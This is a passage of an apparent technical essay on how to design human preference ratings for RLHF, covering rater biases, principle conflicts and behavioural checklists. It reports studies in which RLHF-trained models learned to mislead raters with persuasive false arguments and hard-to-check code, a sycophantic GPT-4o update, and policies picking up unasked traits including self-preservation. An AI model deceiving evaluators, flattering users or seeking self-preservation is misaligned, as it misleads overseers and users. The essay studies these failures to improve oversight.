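| The relevant numbers on display | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |

Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices toward partial return by about ten percentage points, roughly half the effect of training. This was the experiment's only statistically significant shift toward a target (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making made almost no difference, perhaps because the control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well. People asked about immediate outcomes still seemed to consider where the path left the van.

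The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests because the statistical tests treat every pair of paths as a separate observation. Nine people produced all the answers in a group, so one person with an unusual habit could affect about 50 of them. The team also fitted reward functions to the choices, and those from both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than those from the control question. They judged this from the plots and ran no significance test.

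In a follow-up with ten people per group, the map had tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a good decision could turn out badly and a poor one well. The team kept the question about decision-making and added "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make people judge a path by the rewards along it and where the van ended up, not by the quality of the decisions. Neither question significantly shifted choices toward the rule it was meant to encourage, but the new question significantly shifted them toward regret, the rule it was not aimed at. The study reports this result as p < 0.05 in one place and p < 0.01 in another, and because it ran several tests, the result could be due to chance. If the effect is real, a designer can't rely on the intent behind a question to predict how it will change people's choices.

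The results carry over to text only in a general way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models treats a response as a single decision, which largely removes the difference between these rules. The difference could return in long conversations. For example, a tutor's reply that gives the solution has a better immediate outcome, but a reply that gives a hint may be the better decision. No one had taught the sunset raters how to weigh correctness against friendliness in an explanation, so there is no known reward to test a new wording against. Wording can probably change choices, but the size and even the direction of the effect have to be measured on the task at hand.

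Raters' beliefs about the purpose of their answers may also affect how they answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their choices when they thought their answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A sentence about this purpose in the introduction to a rating task could therefore change the ratings even if the question stays the same.

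### How much freedom stated principles leave

A list of principles doesn't determine which response raters should choose. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) breaks a preference judgement into four steps. The rater interprets the request, identifies the relevant principles, decides which takes priority, and picks a response, which is the only step the dataset records.

Buyl and colleagues tried to recover some of that reasoning from finished datasets. They took 21 principles, including "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from the starting list of Collective Constitutional AI, a project for learning principles from users. GPT-4o then compared pairs of responses from two safety datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair and each principle, it decided which response complied better, or that neither did.

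A pair of responses shows consensus if at least one principle favours one response and no principle favours the other. It shows conflict if two principles favour different responses. For example, when a user has a headache, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, but "See a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts. If no principle favours either response, the principles are indifferent and give the rater no guidance.

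Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. More surprisingly, when there was a consensus among the principles, raters went against it in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Buyl and colleagues overstate the case when they call these choices arbitrary. The raters had never seen the 21 principles, and they may have noticed a merit that the list omits. A consensus can also rest on one principle when the other 20 favor neither response. In addition, GPT-4o made every judgment about the principles. Its own overall preferences went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which mainly shows that it agrees with itself. Some of the raters' departures from the consensus were probably mistakes. Two reward models trained on the Anthropic choices went against the consensus in only about 22% and 23% of cases, as expected if training averaged out some of the noise.

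The conflicts are more informative, because they show which principles raters put first. Buyl and colleagues counted how often each principle won against each of the others, then gave each one a weight using a formula like the one the Bradley–Terry model uses for responses. In the Anthropic data, raters gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, which is plausible for data about avoiding harm. However, no principle won all its conflicts, so the raters were not following a strict ranking.

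PKU-SafeRLHF allows a rough test of wording because it has separate labels for the generally preferred, the more helpful and the safer response. Buyl and colleagues used each set of labels to rank principles by priority. About 26% of the pairs of principles reversed order between the general and helpfulness labels, and about 32% between the general and safety labels, with standard errors of around four percentage points. A team that replaces "better" with "safer" should expect the reward model to learn different trade-offs.

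The policy may not learn these trade-offs from the reward model. In the Anthropic data, the two reward models reversed only 14% and 21% of the raters' priorities, but the policies trained with them reversed 71% and 44%, no fewer than before that training. However, Buyl and colleagues measured the policies' priorities by asking each policy to choose between two responses, and a policy may follow the raters' priorities when it writes responses even if it doesn't when it judges them.

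### Detailed or open instructions

Detailed instructions give the developer more control. A company that wants its assistant to put accuracy ahead of warmth can tell raters so, and outsiders can read the rule and criticise it. With open instructions, the trade-off depends on who the raters are, so choosing them can have the same effect as an unwritten instruction. For example, Buyl and colleagues point out that one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting the InstructGPT raters was agreement with its own researchers.

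A detailed guideline doesn't guarantee that raters will agree. Lyu and colleagues gave their raters a guideline with considerations and examples, and accepted only 16 of the 50 people who took a qualification test. A rater still matched the majority of three others only 67% of the time. Agreement varied widely by type of task, from 59.5% on open questions to 74.3% on reasoning about numbers, even though the guideline was the same. The team suggests that people weigh the qualities of open-ended answers differently.

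Examples may help more than a longer list of considerations. When Lyu and colleagues used their guideline as a prompt for a model judge, its agreement with people was 68.4% with their worked examples and 65.6% without them. AlpacaEval's prompt, which has neither the considerations nor examples, reached 66.3%. The differences are small, and human raters may not respond the same way, but these results are a reason to choose examples as carefully as rules.

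Lengthening the list of principles does not remove the need for judgement either. Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles would leave fewer pairs undecided but create more conflicts, and that narrowing the principles would have the opposite effect.

The main drawback of detailed instructions is that raters may stop using what they know. A doctor may see that a cautious reply will send a healthy patient to hospital, but can't act on that knowledge under a rule that always favours referral to an expert. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training experiment suggests that people will follow a rule they only partly accept. Participants trained to judge by partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among those trained to judge by regret, yet the two rules predicted their groups' choices equally well. Although training made choices more consistent,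 reward functions learned from the partial-return group performed worse than those from its control group, which the team attributes to a technical difficulty in learning rewards under that rule.

Instructions should therefore be firm about what the developer has to decide, such as the standpoint to judge from, whether to check facts, and which faults outweigh helpfulness. They can leave more open where raters know the subject better than the person writing the instructions. For the sunset pair, raters could answer "Which response would serve this user better, once you have checked its factual claims?", with a rule that a false explanation loses to a correct one. They would still decide how much a friendly tone counts when both explanations are right. Before adopting such a question, a team can randomly assign raters to answer either it or plain "Which is better?" and see which verdicts change.

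## How overall judgements are biased and exploited

A well-worded question doesn't help raters see a fault they would otherwise miss, and their answers don't show whether they missed a fault or forgave it.

### Which faults lower an overall score

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested which faults an overall score reflects. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets they used. One group of crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important, imagining how happy they would be to receive it.

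A separate group answered ten yes/no questions about errors in the same outputs. The questions covered harmful content, bad grammar, claims to have abilities or opinions that a chatbot doesn't have, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual errors, misstating information from the request, and self-contradiction.

Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the marked errors. Each weight estimates how far the score falls when that error is present. Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and misstatements of the request also lowered the score, but by much less. The four rarest error types had no weight, but each occurred in less than 1% of outputs, so the result doesn't mean that people are indifferent to harmful text.

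Factual errors may carry little weight in the overall scores because people don't mind them much, or because the people who gave those scores didn't spot them. The second explanation is plausible because only the error-marking group was told to look facts up. Either way, a reward model trained on these scores would penalize refusals much more than factual errors. A policy trained with that reward model would then score higher by guessing than by declining when it can't answer correctly.

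### First impressions

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it below the other response more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. They also marked it as less relevant.

But raters also marked the response as less factual and more self-contradictory. Neither fault depends on the prompt, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request and to keep the criteria separate. Ratings for repetition, refusal and formatting didn't get worse. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a poor first impression and then expected to find errors. This would be a halo effect, in which a general impression influences ratings of specific features. Psychologists had described the effect in ratings of people long before language models existed.

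Conversely, completing an error checklist changes the overall judgement that follows. Raters who had just checked an output for errors gave overall scores that tracked almost every error type more closely than the scores of raters who had seen no checklist.

### Confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write in a cautious, assertive, simple or complex style. They generated 1,500 outputs and again had crowd workers mark the errors. They also marked 300 of the outputs themselves to get a better estimate of the true errors. The table gives the share of outputs marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

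| Style | Crowd workers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive text, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers did in assertive text, but more than half as often in cautious text. The pattern was similar for misstatements of the request, which crowd workers marked in 2.6% of assertive outputs and the researchers marked in 19.3%. Simple or complex language made little difference to how many factual errors crowd workers reported.

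The researchers' subset covered five styles with about 60 outputs each, so the figure for each style rests on 15 errors or fewer. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large for that. However, the researchers knew what they were testing and don't claim to be unbiased.

Assertive outputs also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may sound more confident, so this doesn't establish that assertiveness causes high scores. But a reward model trained on the scores would be exposed to the correlation, whatever its cause.

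### Length and formatting

Preferring longer responses is not necessarily a mistake, because they may contain more information. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how strongly length affected reward models and policies in three settings. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more votes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote one good and one deliberately poor reply, so the labels didn't come from people.

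| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's raters favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the reward model trained on their choices had the strongest correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models learned little from most pairs. The pairs the models predicted confidently were mostly ones where the longer response had won, and their confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where it had lost. Length is easy to learn, so it can dominate a reward model's scores when the other reasons for a choice are hard to learn.

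For the last row of the table, the researchers compared responses of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, their rewards hardly differed, so almost all of the gain in reward came from longer responses.

They also trained policies with no learned reward, only a bonus for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the length-only policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward. On the other two datasets, the length bonus did one percentage point better than the learned reward. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may themselves be biased towards longer responses. Yet when the researchers took the longest of eight WebGPT responses from the starting model, those responses were even longer but won only 48% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting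 model discouraged padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

Longer responses differ from shorter ones in many ways besides length. To isolate single features, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature and leave the rest unchanged. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, as did four reward models trained on a popular preference dataset.

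On average, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs. The rate was over 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only 12.6% for lists, which both people and reward models favoured. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

The training data contained milder versions of some of these preferences. When only one of two responses used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. This slight preference for jargon became a strong one in the reward models, although people disliked jargon when it was the main difference between two responses.

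Two features of the study probably inflate the gap between people and models. People were asked to pay close attention to content and formatting and to justify each choice, so they may have judged more carefully than ordinary raters. People could also declare a tie, which counted as a vote against the exaggerated version.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also prefer a response because it agrees with the person who asked. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) looked for this tendency in 15,000 response pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A regression on these features correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

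With the other features held equal, raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. Such matching was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and it conflicts with matching the user's views only when the user is wrong.

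*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines this evidence with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. In three preference datasets, the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Counting how often raters favour agreement therefore overstates the problem, because raters should favour agreement when the user is correct.

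Replacing people with a language model doesn't remove the bias. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people chose the more flattering version about half the time, while three leading models from early 2025 chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

### How selection amplifies a small bias

Since training favours whatever the reward overvalues, a bias in the ratings grows along with quality. Suppose raters score each response by the rule

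rating = quality + 0.5 × assertiveness

and that quality and assertiveness vary independently among the policy's responses to a prompt, each with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the rating is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so its standard deviation is 1.12.

Now let the policy write 16 responses, and keep the one with the highest rating. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's rating is about 1.77 × 1.12 = 1.97. Its expected quality is the rating times the covariance of quality and rating, divided by the variance of the rating:

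quality = 1.97 × 1 / 1.25 = 1.58

assertiveness = 1.97 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.79

Choosing by quality alone would have raised quality by 1.77. The bias reduces that gain by only about a tenth, but it also makes the responses much more assertive, which nobody asked for. The table repeats the calculation for other weights.

| Weight on assertiveness | Gain in quality | Gain in assertiveness |
|---|---|---|
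| 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.58 |

With a weight of 0.5, ordinary checks would reveal little. Raters would pick the better of two random responses 85% of the time, which would satisfy most teams. They would also see an improvement of 1.97 in the selected responses, a quarter more than the true improvement. If Hosking and colleagues are right about confident wording, raters would also be less likely to notice errors in those responses.

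Sampling more responses doesn't change the ratio of quality gained to assertiveness gained. The best of 1,000 would gain 2.90 in quality and 1.45 in assertiveness, which is still two to one. Under the same assumptions, reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength τ ideally produces the same ratio, raising quality by 1/τ and assertiveness by 0.5/τ.

The ratio gets worse when responses differ less in quality. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5 while that of assertiveness stays at 1, the best of 16 responses gains 0.62 in quality and 1.25 in assertiveness. This may well happen late in training, when most of a policy's responses are reasonably good and differ mainly in style.

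### When wrong answers become more convincing

The calculation treats the raters' bias as fixed, but a policy can also learn to write text that raters judge less accurately. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, without any instruction to deceive.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run tests. Both datasets have reliable answers, so the researchers could check the raters as well as the models.

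They trained policies with three rewards. One came from a reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments. Another was based on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two responses. The third, used for programming, approximated human approval by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that raters relied on simple tests.

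| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on answers and arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were barely more correct. With the first reward, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

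The trained policies were better at defending wrong answers. Before training, a policy's argument might support one answer at the start and the other at the end, which made the error easy to spot. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, its false reasoning was subtler and its invented evidence was more persuasive. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to depend on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all of these tests, even though the policy had never seen them.

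Raters tried just as hard after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

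The policies were small by current standards, at about seven billion parameters, and raters with more time might have done better. The programming reward didn't come from human ratings, although it correlated with raters' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63). The Chatbot Arena reward is the strongest evidence against overall judgements, since users had only said which response they preferred. But raters in the evaluations were asked specifically about correctness and were still misled. Asking "Is it correct?" instead of "Which is better?" therefore doesn't stop raters being misled if they can't find the answer in the time they have.

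### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case outside the laboratory is OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which began to reach ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough sycophancy to change the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

According to OpenAI, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes were one of several changes in the update. Others included candidate improvements to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

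An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward lowers the score of a flattering response by 0.2, while user votes raise it by 0.3. If the votes get 10% of the weight in the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.15. If they get half the weight, flattery raises it by 0.05, so training pushes the policy toward flattery even though neither signal has changed.

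A thumbs-up is an overall judgement by a user who sees one response, often has a personal stake in the answer and votes before its consequences are known. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's first statement, which admitted that it had focused "too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may give a thumbs-up to a response that validates a rash plan and regret the plan a month later, but the vote stays positive.

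The votes probably contributed to the sycophancy, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

### Biases that raters don't share

A policy can pick up a trait that raters don't value if it tends to accompany one they do. Suppose raters judge quality perfectly and ignore assertiveness, but the two have a correlation of 0.5 in the policy's responses. Picking the best of 16 responses then raises quality by 1.77 and assertiveness by 0.5 × 1.77 = 0.88. That is more than the 0.79 rise in assertiveness that biased raters produced when the two traits were independent.

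*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrated this with a purpose-built policy. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the policy was supposed to write good responses that mentioned "AI" about half the time and poor responses without the word the rest of the time. GPT-4.1 stood in for raters and ranked four responses per prompt by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

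In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. The split was similar for human raters, at 36.1% and 1.3%. But GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it chose the response without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two responses had much the same content.

The reward model trained on these pairs nevertheless learned to favour the word "AI". Reinforcement learning then raised the share of responses that mentioned it from 19% to nearly 100%, and selecting the best of 16 responses raised the share from 20% to 60%. Hahm and colleagues also found increases in nine other traits, including praise for particular brands, sexist claims and a tendency to seek self-preservation.

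A model in training writes the responses that raters compare, so it shapes the data for its own reward. This process has been called alignment tampering. It can happen without any intent on the model's part whenever preference labels leave out raters' reasons.

A cleaner reward model didn't solve the problem. Four independent reward models preferred responses without "AI" when the content was similar, but using them to select responses still increased the word's frequency because the policy's better responses contained it. Contaminated data also affected policies that had no such correlation. Two ordinary models trained with a reward model from the contaminated pairs mentioned "AI" more often, rising from 10.0% to 21.4% and from 11.0% to 15.0%.

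The effect depended on how strongly the trait was linked to quality. With a weak link, selecting the best of 16 raised the trait's frequency from 11.0% to 33.2%, and with a negligible link there was no increase. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether normal training produces a link strong enough to matter. An odd keyword seems unlikely to become linked to quality by accident, but it is easy to imagine this happening with a confident tone.

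### Faults that nobody listed

Despite these weaknesses, raters making an overall judgement can catch a fault that a fixed list of questions leaves out. A reply to a grieving user might be accurate, relevant and free of repetition, but tactless. If the list has no question about tact, the reply passes every item, whereas a rater asked which of two replies is better can reject it.

Hosking and colleagues' results offer some support for overall scores. Raters who gave these scores hadn't seen a list of errors, but their scores still fell for six of the ten error types. The overall question also covered anything else they cared about, such as whether a product description was good.

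OpenAI did not test GPT-4o for sycophancy before release, and the results of the tests it did run generally looked good. The warning came from an overall judgement, the expert testers' unease. OpenAI later concluded that the testers had noticed a problem its other measurements had not detected.

The users who liked the update were also making overall judgements. Unlike them, the testers knew the company's written standards for the model's behaviour and looked at how it behaved in general, not only at whether one reply pleased them. A rater's overall judgement can reflect an unlisted fault only if the rater knows and sees enough to notice it.

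A general impression is also easy to overrule because it doesn't identify a specific fault. Some of the testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed a vague feeling against positive figures and went with the figures. It has since said that it will block releases on qualitative signals even when user tests look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy. Once someone has named a fault, testers can check for it every time with a specific question.

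### What corrections leave in place

Length is the easiest confound to correct because a program can count it, but attempts to correct it have had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On WebGPT, this reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so a reward model's scores can still correlate with length when its training data is balanced.

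The correction worked best on Stack. Accuracy fell there too, but the policy's responses averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 under the standard method, and the simulated judges preferred them in 57% of comparisons. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward worked less well. Training often failed to raise the reward, and on RLCD, where the reward did rise, the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one. If the judges favored longer responses, these win rates understate the benefit of the corrections.

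Another difficulty is that length may deserve part of its reward. Suppose length and quality have a correlation of 0.5, and raters add an undeserved bonus of half the length to their rating. With all variables again at a standard deviation of 1, selecting the best of 16 has these effects:

| Correction | Gain in quality | Gain in length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Remove only the undeserved bonus | 1.77 | 0.88 |
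| Remove every link between length and reward | 1.53 | 0 |

Removing every link between reward and length harms quality more than leaving the bias alone, because it also discards the information length carries about quality. The best correction still allows responses to get longer. To find it, a team has to know how much of the preference for length is justified, which it can't determine from preference data alone.

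Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected reward models by adding training pairs in which the original preferred response beat an exaggerated version of the rejected one. The models' conflict with human judgement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. In those two cases, the reward models had favoured the feature no more than people did, so the correction pushed them too far. A team should therefore measure how far a reward model departs from careful human judgement before correcting it.

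Correcting one confound can strengthen another. Suppose raters give assertiveness and length a weight of 0.5 each, and both are independent of quality. The highest-rated of 16 responses gains 0.72 in assertiveness. Removing the effect of length raises this gain to 0.79, because assertiveness then accounts for a larger share of the variation in ratings. The gain in quality also rises, from 1.44 to 1.58, so the correction is worth making even though it will make the policy more assertive.

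Methods that don't require a named confound face a similar trade-off. Hahm and colleagues tested two that are meant to make reward models ignore irrelevant features. These kept the share of responses mentioning "AI" to at most 59% and 67%, but the resulting policies beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time, respectively. A method that averages several reward models produced a win rate above 90%, but the share of responses mentioning "AI" reached 100%. Collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model suppressed these mentions only in the fifth round, and quality then improved more slowly.

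None of these corrections adds information that the raters never had. Even a perfect adjustment for length and friendliness would count the votes of raters who believe the false explanation of sunsets.

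## Writing items about observable behaviour

Behavioural items direct raters' attention to features they might otherwise overlook. Raters can answer some of these items just by reading the response, but others depend on knowledge or standards that vary between raters.

### How much the rater has to infer

A countable item, such as "Does the response apologise?", concerns words or acts in the response, so a rater can answer it without knowing the subject. The answer to an interpretive item, such as "Is it condescending?", depends on how a reader would take those words. An evaluative item, such as "Is it factually correct?", requires the rater to compare the response with a standard outside the text.

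| Item | Level | What the rater has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Does it apologise? | Countable | Little beyond knowing the language |
| Does it ask the user a question? | Countable | A rule about rhetorical questions |
| Does it contradict itself? | Interpretive | A reading of both statements and a memory of the first |
| Is it condescending? | Interpretive | A sense of how the user would take it |
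| Does it repeat itself unnecessarily? | Evaluative | A view of how much repetition is useful |
| Does it leave out anything important? | Evaluative | Knowledge of what a full answer contains |
| Is it factually correct? | Evaluative | The facts, or a way to look them up |

The levels shade into one another. Even an apology has borderline cases, such as "I'm afraid I can't open that file."

Many items that designers call behavioural are evaluative, often because of a single adverb. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduced ABC-Eval, a set of 16 yes/no labels for chatbot behaviour. One label applies when a response "inappropriately repeats information" from earlier in the conversation, and another when it accurately uses expert knowledge. Six of the 16 definitions contain "appropriately", "accurately", "excessively" or an opposite of one of these words. A seventh covers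 responses that contradict common knowledge, which raters must also judge by a standard from outside the text.

The same is true of one item for the sunset pair, "Does it make a false factual claim?", because a rater who believes that the sun cools at dusk will answer "no" for the friendly response.

Evaluative items are often the most important ones, so removing them all would be a mistake. But raters need more support to answer them. For example, a team can give a paragraph from a physics textbook to raters who are judging an explanation of sunsets, and ask whether each sentence of the explanation agrees with the textbook. Raters can then answer by reading carefully, without having to remember school physics.

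### Building an item set

Personnel psychologists faced a similar problem when supervisors rated their staff on vague traits such as dependability. In 1963, Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall published a procedure for rating nurses. Head nurses named the qualities that mattered and wrote examples of good, acceptable and poor behaviour for each one. Other nurses received the examples without the headings and assigned each to a quality. Smith and Kendall called this step retranslation, after the practice of checking a translation by turning it back into the original language. They dropped examples that the second group did not reliably assign to their original quality. The remaining examples marked points along a scale, so a supervisor could see what each score meant in practice. Psychologists call the result a behaviourally anchored rating scale.

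In Gary Latham and Kenneth Wexley's behavioural observation scales, published in 1977, a supervisor reports how often they have seen a worker do each thing on a list. The score is the sum of the answers. The designer has already decided which behaviours count as good work, so the supervisor reports only their frequency. Checklists for language models divide the job in much the same way, although their raters can see the whole response and don't have to remember months of work.

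To measure condescension, a team first needs to collect responses that users found condescending and similar ones that they didn't. Bad examples alone don't show where condescension begins. Sometimes there are too few bad examples to start from. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, but their starting model rarely produced harmful text unless users provoked it. They drew on published classifications of harmful language and consulted a legal expert about rules on legal, medical and financial advice before looking for conversations in which the model broke the rules.

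The next step is to name what the responses do. Condescending responses might explain a term that the user has just used correctly, call the question easy, or praise the user for something trivial. Retranslation can test these examples too. If half the raters assign a condescension example such as "As anyone can see, sunlight crosses more air at dusk" to overconfidence, the example is ambiguous or the two items overlap.

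Each item needs a boundary between what counts as the behaviour and what doesn't. ABC-Eval's instructions for antisocial responses list what counts, such as a clear insult, and what doesn't, such as arguing in good faith. In one example, a chatbot replies "You're crazy" to someone who calls pizza the best food. The instructions don't class this as antisocial, because the likely purpose is to express an opinion. Sparrow's rule against financial advice allows general questions about investment. Glaese and colleagues also kept each rule short and self-contained, because raters saw a different rule with each conversation.

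A pilot shows whether people can use the definitions. In the first ABC-Eval pilot, annotators worked through three tasks with four to nine labels each and complained that they had too many labels to remember. Their agreement was 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance as kappa does but can also handle numerical scales and more than two raters. After Finch and colleagues split the work into tasks of one to four related labels, alpha rose to 0.49. Some of the improvement came from having more graduate students in the second pilot, but among graduate students alone alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The size of the effect is uncertain because each pilot used only a few conversations, and the conversations differed between pilots.

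Finch and colleagues used mistakes from these pilots to write three training conversations for each task. After labelling each conversation, annotators saw their mistakes, with explanations. The third conversation was a test, which annotators passed if they made mistakes on fewer than three turns, or fewer than two for the antisocial and uninterpretable labels. In a small pilot, agreement was 0.43 among all four annotators and 0.45 among those who passed, too small a difference to show that screening helped.

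Rare behaviours make pilot results hard to interpret. Suppose a fault occurs in 5% of responses, and each rater independently catches 70% of the faults but also flags 2% of the clean responses. Two such raters agree on 94% of responses, with a kappa of 0.43. If the team fills half the pilot with faulty responses to get more examples, the same raters agree on 77%, but kappa rises to 0.50. The raters' skill hasn't changed, so a team should compare items only on similar mixes of responses.

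The last step is to drop or rewrite weak items. An item that every response passes can't separate good responses from bad ones, but it may be worth keeping as a safeguard if it covers a rare and serious fault, such as threats. If two items nearly always get the same answer, one may be enough.

Dropping items that don't predict overall ratings is risky when the list is meant to catch what those ratings miss. In Hosking and colleagues' study, factual errors influenced overall scores much less than refusals did, which is a reason to ask about factual errors separately.

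### ABC-Eval against ratings and comparisons

ABC-Eval is a method for evaluating finished chatbots, not for training reward models, but its study applied yes/no labels and more familiar formats to the same conversations. Finch and colleagues chose their chatbots in October 2021, over a year before ChatGPT's release. They piloted six and kept four: Blender2, Blender-Decode, BART-FiD-RAG and Emora. Forty-six undergraduates held 400 conversations with these four, 100 per chatbot, averaging about 30 turns. The students held the conversations in pairs, rated each one from 1 to 5, and compared the two in each pair.

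Outside annotators then judged the conversations in four ways. For ABC-Eval, they marked which of the 16 labels applied to each chatbot turn. Some labels were for responses that were uninterpretable, antisocial, empathetic, lacking in empathy, contrary to common sense, irrelevant or redundant, or that ignored the user. The rest were for correct and incorrect use of facts, contradictions of the chatbot's own statements or the user's, talk about the chatbot's preferences or life, follow-ups and changes of topic. For the other three methods, annotators judged eight broader qualities, including consistency, informativeness and overall quality, by rating every turn from 1 to 5, rating whole conversations from 1 to 5, or comparing two conversations side by side.

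A second annotator repeated the work on 100 of the conversations, and agreement was higher for most ABC-Eval labels than for most of the ratings and comparisons. Alpha for the labels ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.8, according to *MEDAL*, a later study of chatbot evaluation (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025). So the worst labels were still unreliable, even though the annotators were trained and the annotation company had picked them for their past performance. Finch and colleagues had also tried crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, but too few passed the training.

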